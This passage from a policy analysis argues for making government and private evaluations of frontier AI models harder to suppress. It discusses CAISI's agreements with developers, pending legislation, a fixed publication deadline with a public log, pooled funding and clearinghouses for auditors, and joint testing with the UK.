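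According to the withdrawn announcement, the companies let CAISI test their models before and after release and in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI wrote that the agreements support information-sharing and voluntary product improvements, but mentioned no right to publish. CAISI doesn't appear to have released the agreements themselves.

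An institute in this position will find it easier to report on some models than others. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and test it, so Z.ai can't block a report by withholding access, but OpenAI can withhold its next unreleased model if it dislikes a report. Most leading downloadable models are Chinese and most leading closed ones are American, so dependence on developers and political direction both push CAISI towards publishing on Chinese models. CAISI's published record could therefore lean against China even if its staff had no bias.

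A developer should see a draft before publication so it can correct mistakes and point out dangerous details, but this review creates another risk if the developer can also refuse permission to publish. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. That disclosure lets readers allow for the company's influence. An institute would do better to give the developer a fixed period for comments and no veto.

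UK AISI's terms don't remove the problem, because they leave it wide discretion over what to publish. In a 2024 policy paper, it promised to publish selected results but withhold proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. Its testing record is more impressive. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. This is only rough evidence of which institute tested better, since CAISI may have found weaknesses that remain confidential and each company chose what to report.

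UK AISI is also close to its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 the government chose a former GCHQ (British signals intelligence) official as interim director. UK AISI's better record seems to rest on money, staff and good relations rather than legal protection, and a future government could change all three.

The EU's code of practice sets stronger terms. Companies whose models could pose systemic risks need to give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). A right of access takes up developers' staff time and computing power and creates some risk of leaks, but it makes it harder for a company to punish an evaluator for an unwelcome result.

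### Bills to put CAISI on a legal footing

Congress has not formally authorised CAISI, so an administration can rename, redirect or close it without a vote. The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would give CAISI a legal basis and calls for a study of moving it out of NIST. The House science committee approved the bill on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the vote was unanimous, and that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the committee the following month that CAISI needed more resources to recruit testers.

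Transformer argues that a legal basis would help insulate CAISI from political influence. It would make CAISI harder to abolish and might help with recruitment. It wouldn't by itself have prevented the June halt, because officials can hold back reports even from a body established by law. To prevent that, Congress would have to write a duty to publish into the bill. More money wouldn't help much either if the White House still controlled what CAISI published.

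The House does not appear to have voted on H.R. 9363, and the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January 2027. The larger Great American AI Act would also give CAISI a legal basis. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would authorise CAISI's funding for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. A multi-year authorisation gives some protection, but Congress still has to appropriate the money each year.

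*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes another bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who also sponsored H.R. 9363. The reported changes cover state laws, incident reports and audits of AI systems that help build new ones, rather than CAISI's independence.

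Democrats won both chambers in November and will control the committees from January. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. A law that limits the White House's control over CAISI would therefore need Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Budd's letter and the unanimous committee vote suggest that some Republicans would support a stronger CAISI, though Budd asked for publication as a favour rather than a legal duty.

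### A fixed rule for publication

Congress could require CAISI to publish every assessment of a released model within 30 days of finishing the assessment. For an unreleased model, the 30 days would start when the model is released. Officials could withhold only the kinds of material listed in advance, such as working exploits or trade secrets, and would have to publish the rest. CAISI met such a deadline with GLM-5.2, so the rule wouldn't demand an unusual pace.

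A public log would support the rule. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but its announcement didn't list them. Each log entry could give the completion date, the type of test, whether the report was public, and the reason if it wasn't. For secret tests, a yearly total would be enough. If the log showed 20 assessments and only the two on Chinese models were public, members of Congress could ask why the other 18 weren't.

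Some developers might share less before release because they would know a report was coming. A deadline could also encourage officials to stop a test before it finished, so the log should record when each assessment started. An administration could still abuse the security exception, but an inspector cleared to read the withheld reports would make that harder. CAISI could start the log without a new law if the Commerce Department allowed it.

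### Who pays the testers and who chooses them

Private evaluators could publish when a government institute can't, but most need income from the companies they test. A pooled fund would make them less dependent on any one company. If six developers each paid $5 million a year into a fund and one left after a harsh report, the fund would lose 17% of its income, while an evaluator that worked only for that company would lose all of its income.

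Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit run such a fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This would reduce the antitrust problems that arise when competitors pool money. The fund would accept only assessors with good security and a record in red-teaming. Those conditions exclude amateurs, but they could also exclude new groups that have not yet had a chance to build a record. Payments fixed for several years would protect the fund better than yearly gifts.

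Even people who campaign for outside audits find it hard to avoid money from inside the industry. The Decoder reports that AVERI, an institute founded by former OpenAI employee Miles Brundage, raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. Brundage says these donors want more accountability. An employee's donation gives the employer less control than a company contract would, but the institute should still name its donors.

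A second proposal is to license private evaluators. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by fathomai, promotes a version in which the government sets the safety outcomes, licensed organisations check whether AI systems meet them, and companies volunteer for checks in return for a trusted label and more legal certainty. Competition between evaluators might improve their methods, but it could also reward leniency, because a company that expects a poor result will look for the evaluator least likely to give one.

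In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed a federal clearinghouse in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*. It would accredit and oversee auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. If one of five auditors is lenient, a company that chooses its own can pick that auditor every time, but with random assignment it would get the lenient one in about one of every five audits.

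The federation argues that Congress needs a new arrangement because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened independent agencies. One of them, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to fire such agencies' leaders. If the federation is right, Congress can't protect CAISI just by making its director hard to fire. Spreading the testing across private firms would help, because an administration would find it harder to silence several auditors than one office in the Commerce Department.

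But the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body, and an administration could appoint a loyal head who accredited friendly firms or threatened to remove critical ones. Published criteria, random assignment and a right of appeal would reduce that risk. The opt-in fee is a more serious weakness, because the developers most in need of an audit can decline to join. Requiring them to join would fix this but would be harder to get through Congress. The clearinghouse would also need agreed testing methods, which the standards bodies don't yet have, and auditors would still need access to the models.

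### Testing with other governments

Joint assessments offer protection without a new agency. If CAISI and UK AISI each hold the results of a test, one government can't suppress them unless the other agrees or has promised not to publish alone. The two institutes already have a memorandum on sharing research and tests. Joint work would be a reliable safeguard if the partners agreed in advance that either could publish after a fixed delay, with dangerous details removed.

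Kimi K3 was an easy case because neither government had a reason to protect Moonshot. An unreleased American model would be harder. Its developer would have to give access to both institutes, each government would worry about the other's leaks, and Britain might not want to embarrass an ally or a company that funds its research grants. More partners would make results harder to suppress, but would also slow the work and add security checks. It would be sensible to start with a released American model that all the partners can reach through ordinary customer accounts, because then neither the developer nor the White House would have to give permission.
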